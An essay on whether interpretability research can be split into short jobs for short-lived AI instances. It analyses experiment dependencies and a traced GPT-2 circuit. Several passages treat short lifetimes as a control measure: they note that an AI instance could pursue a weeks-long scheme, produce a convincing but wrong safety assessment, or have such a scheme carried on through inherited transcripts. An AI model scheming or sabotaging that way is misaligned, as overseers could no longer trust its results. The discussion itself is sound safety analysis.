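# Whether interpretability investigations can be split into short independent jobs

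## Circuits, features and the experiments used to study them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output, by studying the numbers the network computes in between. A researcher usually measures something inside the network, forms a hypothesis about it, tests the hypothesis with an experiment, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. Language models can now do a good part of this work, which raises the question of whether a laboratory could split an investigation into small jobs and give each one to a separate AI instance that stops once it has handed in its result.

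The question arises from a larger plan to automate safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes a leading proposal for aligning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under this proposal, AI agents would take over a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* considers systems about as productive per hour as a top researcher at a frontier laboratory, and expects many thousands of them to run in parallel. The reason for automating, according to the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, which may have to be done quickly if AI progress is fast.

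The plan does not require short-lived instances, since thousands of copies could each work for a month. A stricter version limits each instance to one bounded job, after which it stops. An instance that runs for an hour has little time to pursue a scheme that needs weeks, and a supervisor can check its small result against a correspondingly narrow brief. However, anything the instance worked out but did not write down is lost when it stops.

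Interpretability is a hard test of whether research can be split into short independent jobs. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about research that people can check through empirical feedback or formal methods, and single interpretability experiments give empirical feedback quickly. It is much harder to check a conclusion drawn from many such experiments. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this sort of "fuzzy" task, and argue that even agents with no intention of sabotage could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

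### The parts of a language model

The running example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent language model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) uses it as one of six test cases for automated circuit analysis. A simple rule gives the right answer by dropping the name that occurs twice and outputting the other. But a model could reach "Mary" some other way, and the output alone does not show which method it used.

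The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use because it is small enough to study closely, each vector has 768 numbers. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the last position, the word "to", the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The model predicts "Mary" if the layers have together added enough in the direction that raises the score of "Mary".

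Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "to", a head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, then adds a weighted average of information from those positions. A head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" and copies the name forward will push the output towards "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. An MLP layer applies the same nonlinear calculation to each position separately. At the word "store", it might add information associated with shops, but it can use information from "Mary" only if an earlier head has brought it over.

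Heads and MLP layers are units of the architecture, and they do not always correspond to anything a person would recognise. A single neuron in an MLP layer may respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore also work with features, which are directions or units in a network's internal activity that respond to a recognisable pattern. In the example, one feature might be active on any first name, and another only on the second "John", marking a name that has already occurred.

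Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network trained on the activity of the network being studied. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃, … and approximates each activity vector x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, where b is a constant vector and the strengths f are zero or positive. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many strengths above zero at once, so that only a few dictionary entries describe any one token. Each entry is a candidate feature, but the autoencoder doesn't label it, so someone has to work out what it responds to, commonly by reading the passages on which it is most active. This method can't be used to study anything the reconstruction leaves out.

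A circuit is a set of connected components (heads, MLP layers or features) that together carry out one behaviour of a network. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) single out Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small as a landmark. That circuit has 26 heads, and well over a hundred of the model's heads are outside it.

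### The experiments

The easiest thing to examine is an attention pattern, the weights that a head computes from a given position. If a head at "to" puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", that is a good hint about what the head does. But the pattern shows only where the head gets information, not what information it takes or whether the rest of the network uses it. Patterns also vary between texts. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token got the largest weight in only 42% of cases.

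The logit lens takes the residual stream vector h at an intermediate layer and applies the conversion that normally comes only at the end of the model: p = softmax(W · LN(h)), where LN is the model's final normalisation step, W is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Applied layer by layer at the word "to", it might show "Mary" and "John" about equally likely through most layers and "Mary" pulling ahead in the last few, which shows when the answer appears. It reveals little about intermediate information that does not resemble an output word, such as a marker for "this name is a repeat", and it does not establish causation.

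Finding causes requires intervening on the model. Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures how much the model's output changes for the worse. If the model's preference for "Mary" collapses without a certain head, that head was necessary on this input, but the experiment does not show what it contributed. A null result does not show that the head was unused, because another head may compensate once the first is removed.

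Activation patching is more precise. It replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another to see whether the output changes. Consider a counterfactual in which Mary does the giving: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right continuation is now "John". The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual, saves the output of one head at the word "to", then runs the original sentence with the saved output in place of the head's own. Researchers usually measure the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". If patching lowers that difference from, say, 3 to 1, the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

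The choice of prompt pair determines what patching tests. The two sentences above differ in which name repeats, so patching between them tests whether the head carries that information. A researcher who instead changes only "Mary" to "Sarah" is testing whether the head carries the identity of the name. Patching can therefore answer quite precise causal questions, but only about the difference the researcher built into the prompts, and a badly chosen pair gives a clear result about the wrong difference.

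Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. If adding the supposed "repeated name" feature at the position of "Mary" makes the model answer "John", then that direction is enough to change the behaviour. This doesn't show whether the model relies on the direction without steering, and adding a large vector can put the network into states that no ordinary text would produce.

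On a model the size of GPT-2 small, each of these experiments needs only a few runs of the network and finishes in seconds. Yet Haklay and colleagues note that circuit analysis has typically required substantial time and several researchers, so most of the labour must go into choosing the experiments and interpreting the results.

### Finding the parts and explaining them

Researchers studying a circuit distinguish localisation, which is finding the components that take part in a behaviour, from explanation, which is saying what each component does. For the Mary-and-John behaviour, localisation gives a list of 26 heads, and part of the explanation is that a particular head on that list copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

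Khan and colleagues give a simple example, in which a two-layer transformer reads a string of symbols and outputs, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that were "x". Localisation identifies two components, the MLP in the first layer and one attention head in the second. The MLP marks each symbol as "x" or not, and the head averages the marks. Nobody could infer this explanation from the list of components alone, but it is easy to test once somebody has proposed it.

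Localisation has been automated much further than explanation. The ACDC method prunes the graph of a model's connections by testing them with interventions, and later methods estimate each connection's importance faster with attribution scores. The researcher chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the measure of success in advance, and the procedure then runs without a hypothesis about what the components mean. People still do most of the explanation. Haklay and colleagues and Khan and colleagues therefore both give their systems an already localised circuit and ask only for the roles of its parts.

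Khan and colleagues modeled their system, HyVE, on the working loop of a human researcher. For each component, it writes and runs code to inspect attention patterns and activity, then proposes a hypothesis. Next it writes a validation plan specifying which results would support or refute the hypothesis, runs the intervention, and gives a verdict. If the hypothesis is refuted, HyVE uses it as context when proposing the next one.

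HyVE is an interpretability agent, a language model with tools that chooses its own experiments on a network and revises its hypotheses based on the results. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, works similarly. It starts with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten prompts. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five plausible hypotheses and requests further experiments, giving a reason for each. In one case, to test whether a head's behaviour was specific to giving, the agent wrote a new prompt about two people in a park, one of whom talks to the other. This experiment was not in the original plan and tested a hypothesis the agent had formed from earlier readings.

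A one-shot explainer produces one explanation from a fixed set of experimental results. Haklay and colleagues built one for comparison. They applied all their tools to ten prompts, drew the counterfactual sentences for patching at random from the task's dataset, and gave all the results to the same language model to interpret once. Such a job is short and self-contained by construction, but it can't include a new experiment to test a particular doubt.

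### How long a short job can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, then fits a logistic curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from that time. The curve is 1 / (1 + exp(b · log t − a)), where t is the human time and a and b are fitted to the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the predicted chance of success is one half, which occurs when log t = a/b. The horizon measures human working time, and a model may work much faster, so an instance can complete a day's worth of human work in a short run.

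In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The critic Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks are all software development, and that the model has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95% success. The complaint is fair, but how much it matters depends on the job. A 50% failure rate is tolerable when a supervisor can recognise a failed job and run it again, but it makes the results unusable when wrong ones look right.

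METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave a newer and larger figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times behind the new figure are mostly estimates, so it deserves less weight than its size suggests.

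Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. This suggests that splitting five-hour tasks into half-hour jobs makes each job considerably easier for the model, while splitting those into three-minute jobs makes them little easier and leaves many more pieces to reassemble.

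Figures from working laboratories are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve the company's models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, calculates from company data that the horizon on real tasks at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was four hours.

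So brevity is now purely a design choice for some jobs, but not for all. A patching run with the prompts, component and measure all specified is a small programming task, and current models are more than capable of it. Deciding which patching run is worth doing is closer to the judgement tasks in METR's November update. By Faisal's account, those tasks included designing evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none good enough to use.

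## When one experiment depends on the result of another

Suppose a researcher studying the Mary-and-John sentence wants to ablate each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately. The researcher can write down all 144 experiments beforehand, so 144 instances could run them at once. Suppose the results single out one head at the word "to", and the researcher wants to know which earlier heads supply it with information. This requires patching that head's inputs. The patching experiment has a sequential dependence on the ablations, which means that nobody can specify it until the ablation results identify the head.

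Two other relations are easy to confuse with this one. Sometimes a researcher needs one result only to interpret another. If ablating a head lowers the score of "Mary" relative to "John" by 0.4, the researcher can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing the effect of ablating a typical head. But both measurements can run at the same time, because the researcher only needs to compare them afterward. In other cases, the same worker has to run a whole series of experiments because they have learned something they didn't write down, such as a sense of which attention patterns are unusual for this model. This can happen even when no experiment determines which one to run next. For example, one person who rates a thousand features for clarity will probably be more consistent than a thousand people who rate one each.

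The claim that an investigation "cannot be split" can mean that its experiments cannot run in parallel, because each has to wait for the result of the one before. It can also mean that one worker cannot hand the investigation to another, because the new worker would lack something the previous one knew. If twelve experiments each depend on the one before, twelve instances might still complete them one after another, with each running one experiment and leaving notes for the next.

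### How long an investigation takes

The depth of an investigation, D, is the number of experiments in the longest chain in which each depends on the one before. Its width is the number of experiments that could run at the same time because none depends on another, and it usually changes during the investigation. The total work, W, is the time one worker would need to run every experiment. If every experiment takes an hour, D is also the duration of the longest chain in hours. If the experiments differ in length, D in the formula below is that duration, not the count.

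With p workers, the time T that the investigation takes satisfies

max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ D + (W − D)/p.

The lower limit holds because p workers can do at most p hours of work in an hour, and no number of workers can run a chain faster than one experiment after another. Ronald Graham published the upper limit in 1969, and *Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2022) restates and improves it. The upper limit holds as long as no worker is idle while an experiment is ready to run. We can trace a chain backwards from the last experiment to finish, going each time to the prerequisite that finished latest, until we reach an experiment with no prerequisites. At every moment, either an experiment on this chain is running, or the next one is ready and all p workers are busy with other experiments. If the chain has length D, running it takes D hours, and the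 other W − D hours of work can keep all p workers busy for at most (W − D)/p hours, so the total is at most D + (W − D)/p hours. If the chain is shorter, this total is smaller.

If an investigation has 60 one-hour experiments and the longest chain of dependent experiments has 12, one worker needs 60 hours. Ten workers need at least 12 hours, because the experiments in the chain must run in order, and at most 12 + 48/10 = 16.8 hours. With 48 workers the upper limit is 13 hours. No number of workers can finish in less than 12 hours, so the largest possible speed-up is W/D = 60/12, or fivefold.

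The upper limit is often too pessimistic. An example from He and colleagues has two processors, 10 units of work and a longest chain of 6, for which Graham's formula gives 8 units of time. When every job takes its full time, their schedule finishes in 7. The formula divides the 4 units of work outside the chain evenly between the processors, but 3 of those units belong to a single job that has to run in one piece, so more of the work overlaps with the chain.

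The formula doesn't require any worker to last longer than one experiment. Sixty instances that each run for an hour can meet the same limits as ten that run all day, provided that handovers take no time. If each new instance needs half an hour to read the notes, the chain takes 18 hours instead of 12, and the total work rises from 60 hours to 90. Each round of decisions may also add overhead. *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) describes an institute where technicians run batches of experiments that scientists suggest, and every meeting to choose the next batch adds coordination work. Such an institute may prefer to run more experiments than necessary if it can hold fewer meetings.

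### Turning a chain into a batch

Some chains of dependent experiments can be replaced by experiments that all run at once. The clearest example is group testing, which began in 1943 when Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples from American conscripts to screen them for syphilis. A negative pool clears everyone in it, and a positive pool contains at least one infected person. An interpretability researcher can similarly ablate a group of components together and check whether the behaviour fails.

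Suppose exactly one of 1,024 known components is responsible for a behaviour, and ablating a group of components shows without error whether the group contains it. A researcher can ablate 512 components, learn which half contains the cause, split that half, and continue until one component remains after ten tests. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes this halving procedure as the core of many adaptive methods, in which each test can depend on earlier results.

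The researcher could also choose all ten tests beforehand, by numbering the components from 0 to 1,023 and writing each number with ten binary digits. The first test ablates every component whose first digit is 1, the second every component whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative one gives the number of the cause. If only the first and last tests are positive, for instance, the number is 1000000001, or 513 in decimal. Nine tests would not be enough for either method, because nine yes-or-no results can form only 512 patterns. The batch has a depth of one, compared with ten for the chain, and takes no extra work.

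Real networks rarely meet this example's assumptions. Ablating half of a network's components would probably destroy the behaviour whichever component was responsible, so the clear yes or no is an idealisation. Several other things can go wrong even with a clear result.

If there are several causes, the binary code becomes ambiguous. Components 1 and 2 together make the last two tests positive, which is also what component 3 would do alone, so a batch that guarantees the right answer has to be larger. Aldridge and colleagues show that finding k causes among n candidates takes about k · log₂(n/k) tests if they are chosen in turn. If they are all run in a single batch that guarantees the answer, the number grows at least as fast as k², until testing every candidate separately takes fewer tests. Suppose 26 of the 1,024 components matter, which is the number of heads in the Mary-and-John circuit.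 Repeated halving finds them all in at most 287 tests. The standard one-batch design, which puts every uninvolved component in at least one negative test, needs more than 630.

But a batch can still be attractive here, because it finishes in one round and never needs more than 1,024 tests, which is enough to test every component separately. That is less than four times the 287 tests of repeated halving. Aldridge and colleagues report that if the researcher accepts a small chance of error and causes are rare enough, one batch needs hardly more tests than an adaptive method, and that two rounds are enough across a much wider range of rarity. The first round produces a nearly correct list of causes. In the second, the researcher tests each component on that list individually and searches the rest for the few causes the first round missed.

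Components that back each other up, as some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit do, are harder to find. If two separate routes through the network can each produce the behaviour, it fails only when the researcher ablates at least one component from each route. Testing components singly therefore gives 1,024 negative results, and testing every pair takes 523,776 experiments. Bui and Scarlett (2023), in *Concomitant Group Testing*, studied this problem mathematically and suggested applications including chemical reactions and drug combinations. If each route has up to s components, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to s when they are chosen step by step, and roughly in proportion to s³ when they are run in one batch with a guaranteed answer. Randomised tests remove most of this gap if the researcher knows roughly how many components each route has and accepts a 1% chance of failure.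 The number of tests then grows roughly in proportion to s with two rounds, or with a single batch if the routes are of similar size.

The problem gets much harder if the important combinations can be of any kind. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (2025) cites Angluin and Chen's proof that finding m hidden groups of up to k items takes at least on the order of (2m/k)^(k/2) tests, where a test is positive only if it contains a whole group. Ignoring constant factors, finding 60 groups would take at least 60 tests for pairs, 900 for groups of four and 8,000 for groups of six. This limit still applies when each test is chosen after seeing the earlier results, so a single long-running researcher would face the same problem.

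The number of interventions needed in a single batch also depends on what the researcher can intervene on. Suppose 1,024 variables lie in a line, influence spreads outwards from one unknown starting point, and the researcher can intervene on only one variable at a time. An intervention in the middle shows which side the starting point is on, so a researcher who sees each result before choosing the next intervention can halve the remaining possibilities each time. A researcher who chooses everything in advance must intervene on at least one end of every link, which takes about 512 interventions. Choo and Shiragur found that with n variables and r rounds, the number of interventions in the worst case grows as r · n^(1/r), for r up to log₂ n. Ignoring constant factors, that is 1,024 for one round, 64 for two, 30 for three and 20 for ten, so most of the reduction comes from adding a second round.

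None of these methods helps if the true answer is missing from the list of candidates. In the ten-test batch, component 0 belongs to no group, so the researcher takes ten negative results to mean that it is the cause. But the results would also all be negative if the cause were something nobody listed. An eleventh test that ablates all 1,024 components would expose the mistake, but it wouldn't show where else to look. This problem matters most when a researcher is trying to explain what a head does, because they can list every head in GPT-2 small but not every rule a head might follow, and they often think of the right rule only after seeing an odd result.

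### Preparing for every outcome

A researcher can also avoid waiting by running the follow-up experiments for every possible result. In the example at the start of this section, the researcher had to find an important head before examining which earlier heads feed into it. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and testing all of them at five seconds each takes about 13 hours of computing. This is feasible, though wasteful for someone who wants to know about only one head.

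The number of experiments needed to prepare for every outcome grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each experiment has three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Four steps then require one experiment at the first step, three at the second, nine at the third and 27 at the fourth, for a total of 40. A chain of D steps needs (3^D − 1)/2. For 12 steps that is 265,720 experiments, only 12 of which lie on the path that the results follow.

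A laboratory does not have to choose between these extremes. It can prepare for a few steps, run all of those experiments at once, and use the results to plan the next round. For a chain of 12 steps with three outcomes each, the totals are:

| Rounds | Steps covered in each round | Experiments in total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 52 |
| 3 | 4 | 120 |
| 2 | 6 | 728 |
| 1 | 12 | 265,720 |

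With 40 instances and one-hour experiments, the laboratory could finish in three hours instead of twelve by doing ten times the work. But somebody would have to write all the follow-ups, including those for outcomes that never occur. The plan also assumes that the researcher knows the three outcomes in advance. If the second experiment gives a result that fits none of them, the prepared follow-ups are of little use and the researcher has to work out what to do next.

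### The argument for long-running workers

The argument that interpretability work resists splitting has four premises:

1. Researchers often cannot specify the next experiment until they have seen the result of the last one.
2. Chains of such experiments are long.
3. A wider batch cannot replace these chains at an acceptable cost.
4. Written notes cannot carry everything that the next step needs.

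The conclusion is that the work calls for long-running workers. The first three premises show only that an investigation takes many rounds, which a series of short-lived instances could still carry out if their notes were good enough. But more rounds require better notes. If, for illustration, each handover has a 95% chance of preserving everything the next instance needs, a chain of twelve instances has about a 57% chance of getting through all eleven handovers. If the laboratory can compress the work into three rounds, there are only two handovers and the chance rises to about 90%.

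*You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of several months of work with AI agents, gives some support to the first premise. Goodfire describes research as "inherently non-linear" and argues that no checklist of steps can capture the most ambitious questions. But the account also contains good evidence for the other side. Goodfire found that after a successful first experiment, models propose surprisingly good follow-ups, which researchers can typically run in parallel. It also found that research questions depend on one another less tightly than engineering tasks do. So researchers may well need one result before they can plan the next stage, but that stage might consist of twenty experiments that don't depend on each other. Goodfire is reporting a general impression, though, and doesn't say how many of the follow-ups were independent.

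A researcher's log can easily give the wrong idea of how long the chains are. One person with one computer runs experiments one after another whether or not they depend on each other, so a log of 60 experiments might have a depth of 60 or of 5. Dead ends increase the total work, but they increase the depth only if the researcher needed to see them fail before choosing what to do next. Even a real dependence might come from the chosen method rather than the problem. In the halving procedure, for example, each of the ten tests depends on the one before, but a batch of ten gives the same answer. Measuring depth therefore requires working out, for each experiment, which earlier results the researcher needed and whether another design would have made them unnecessary.

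The third premise looks strongest when the only alternative to a chain is a single enormous batch. It is much weaker against a plan with two or three rounds, which removes most of the extra experiments in the examples above. Running an experiment on a small model takes seconds, and gradient-based methods can estimate the effects of many interventions at once, so a laboratory can run many experiments that turn out to be unnecessary. Reading the results takes more work. Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck in scaling up experiments by agents, and people have far more to check in a batch of 728 experiments than in a chain of 12, unless software can reliably discard the irrelevant branches.

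Whether instances can be short-lived depends most on the fourth premise. Goodfire calls software development "more Markovian than research", meaning that a developer can often work from the current state of the code without knowing its history. A researcher relies on Slack discussions, ideas that colleagues tried and dropped, and intuitions from weeks of working together. Goodfire also considers the lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation of its agents. However, it was using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best.

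However, people never wrote down most of the missing context in Goodfire's description, whereas nearly everything a language model agent learns during a job is already in its transcript, the record of what it read, wrote and received from its tools. A laboratory could give the whole transcript to a fresh instance of the same model, which would then be in almost the same position as the old one. If the transcript is too long for the model to read at once, the old instance would have needed a summary too. This is a strong objection to the claim that only a long-running worker can continue the investigation. But passing on full transcripts could weaken the safety case for short-lived instances, since a series of them could also inherit a scheme that takes weeks to carry out.

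## How a circuit was traced in practice, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how each group of heads led them to the next, so their circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence is a good case for measuring how much each step depends on earlier ones. They started at GPT-2 small's output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for heads that influenced the ones they had just found. They ended with 26 attention heads in seven groups.

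The researchers first measured how well the model did the task on 100,000 sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average than the wrong one, and it scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences. Most of the later experiments measure how an intervention changes this score difference.

Their main tool was path patching, a variant of activation patching. Ordinary patching replaces a head's output for the whole network, so a change in the answer might have come through any later head. Path patching changes only what one head passes directly to a chosen target, such as the final scores or the input of one later head. The replacement activity comes from a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. The researcher reruns the original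 sentence with one head's output taken from the three-name sentence and all other heads held at their original outputs. The researcher records what the target receives, then gives the target this altered input in a final run and lets the rest of the network respond. If the score difference shrinks, the direct connection from the head to the target matters. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

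### Working back from the output

The team first patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads to the final scores, at the word "to". Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) contributed most to the preference for "Mary". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduced that preference. The first three heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called the three heads name movers.

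Finding the name movers did not explain why they attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head computes a query at its current position and a key at every position it can attend to, and the match between the two sets the attention weight. A third vector, the value, carries the information the head copies. The team already knew that the name movers' values copy names, and expected the keys at "Mary" to hold little information about the task because that name comes so early in the sentence. They therefore patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect, and patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The team called these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. The team had to find the name movers before starting this search, because it tested which heads affect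 the name movers' queries.

The S-inhibition heads put about half their attention on the second "John", so the team next looked for heads that supply information at that word. Of the four that stood out, two attend from the second "John" back to the first, and the team called these duplicate-token heads. The other two attend to the word just after the first "John" ("went" in the example). Earlier researchers had seen this pattern in induction heads, which respond to text of the form A B … A by attending to B and predicting that B will come next. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each word, which word came before it. The team looked for these earlier heads by patching paths into the induction heads' keys at "went", and found two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with less distinct attention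 patterns, one duplicate-token head and two induction heads.

Explaining what the S-inhibition heads pass on took a different experiment. They might lead the name movers to avoid the name "John" wherever it occurs, or to avoid the position where "John" first stood. The team built six datasets that preserved, randomised or reversed the information about the name, and preserved or reversed the information about the position. They then patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each dataset into the original sentences. The resulting score difference was close to

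2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 if the position information is original and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is original, random or reversed. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both reversed, the model preferred the wrong name by 3.16.

The team suspected that the position information came from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching altered positions into those heads produced at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names produced less than 8%. To design this test, the team had to know which heads provide input to the S-inhibition heads and that position was the more important signal.

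### Backup heads

The team now hypothesised that three name movers write the answer, so removing all three should largely destroy the model's preference for "Mary". They replaced the outputs of all three with averages taken over the three-name sentences, but the score difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the search for heads that affect the output, with the name movers still disabled, and found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight strongest that were not already in another group and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the original name movers. The other four have different attention patterns, and the team did not study them closely. Head 10.7, which had pushed against the right answer, now pushed slightly towards it.

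Testing one head at a time could not have revealed this, because the backup heads have only small effects while the name movers are working. A researcher who did not know which heads were the name movers could knock out every group of three, but there are 487,344 of them. Knowing which heads they were reduced the search to one group.

But the knockout needed only the list of name movers, so the team could have run it right after the first search, alongside the search for S-inhibition heads, even though it comes last in their account. A laboratory could also make it a standing rule to knock out every group it finds and search again. An instance could follow that rule without noticing anything surprising, although researchers saw the need for it only after a surprising result.

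The MLP layers were a similar reason for caution. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but knocking out all of them together made the model rank the wrong name above the right one. The team left studying the role of these layers for later work.

The backup heads changed the hypothesis from "these three heads produce the name" to "several heads can produce the name, and each one's contribution depends on which others are working." They also changed the standard for a finished circuit, because a test of faithfulness, which measures whether the circuit alone performs like the whole model, could not show whether backup heads were missing. With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the 26 heads kept 87% of the original score difference, but a smaller circuit of 13 heads with no backup heads did about as well.

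Wang and colleagues added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked that both changed by a similar amount. There are about 67 million ways to choose which of the 26 heads to remove, so they tried a sample. When they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, the two changed by similar amounts. They then searched for sets that would make the circuit and model disagree. Starting with no heads removed, they tried ten random heads, removed the one that most increased the disagreement, and repeated. They found combinations for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original score difference of 3.56. These combinations mixed heads from different groups, and the team could not say what was missing from the circuit.

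Each choice in that search depends on the one before, but a program can make every choice by a fixed rule, so a single short-lived instance could run the whole search. This kind of dependence makes an investigation hard to divide only when someone has to use judgement to choose the next experiment.

### Depth and width

The table lists the main experiments, what each needed from earlier results, and how many measurements could run in parallel. The head counts after the first row are calculated from the model's architecture, since only heads in earlier layers can feed a given head.

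| Experiment | Needed from earlier results | Size of the batch | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch paths from heads to the output | Nothing | 144 heads | 3 name movers and 2 heads that oppose them |
| Patch paths into the name movers' queries | The name movers | 120 heads | 4 S-inhibition heads |
| Patch S-inhibition heads from altered sentences | The S-inhibition heads and their effect on attention | 6 datasets | Separate position and name signals |
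| Patch paths into S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values | The S-inhibition heads and the word they attend to | 96 heads, three times | 3 duplicate-token and 4 induction heads |
| Patch paths into induction heads' keys and queries | The induction heads | 72 heads, twice | 2 previous-token heads |
| Patch altered positions into duplicate-token and induction heads | Those heads and the position signal | A few patches | The source of the position signal |
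| Knock out the name movers and search again | The name movers | 1 knockout and 141 heads | 8 backup heads |
| Test the whole circuit | All 26 heads | Dozens of combinations | 87% faithfulness, with gaps in completeness |

Finding the heads took four searches in sequence, starting at the output and moving to the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads' values, and then the induction heads' keys. With the experiments that explained the heads included, the longest chain had a depth of about six: the output search, the search that found the S-inhibition heads, the study of their effect on the name movers' attention, the six datasets, the test of where the position signal comes from, and the test of the whole circuit. The width, or number of jobs that could run in parallel, was between 120 and 288 during the searches and much smaller during the experiments that tested an explanation.

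Much of the work of characterising heads doesn't have to wait for earlier results. A laboratory could record attention patterns and compute copying scores for all 144 heads before starting, because neither requires knowing which heads matter. The team did score every head on random repeated tokens to see which ones attend to duplicates or to the previous token.

The searches contain 837 path-patching measurements in total, which one machine would finish in about 70 minutes at the five seconds per experiment assumed earlier. Hundreds of parallel workers could therefore save about an hour of computing, but they would not shorten the time a researcher spends looking at the S-inhibition heads' attention, suspecting that two different signals are involved, and devising six datasets to separate them.

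### An expectation that turned out wrong

The Mary-and-John team started with a plausible algorithm for the task and mostly confirmed it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had a less accurate starting point when they studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing each word as it came and settling the rhyme only at the end of the line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" but found that it did. One of the researchers has since described this more cautiously, saying that the team had several hypotheses and that planning was not obviously the best of them until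 they saw the evidence.

The evidence came from an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on a single prompt. Tracing back from "rabbit", the researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the second line with "habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the same position in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. They also tried intervening at every other position in the first poem, but it worked only at the line break. A second graph, traced back from "like", showed that the same "rabbit" features had also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

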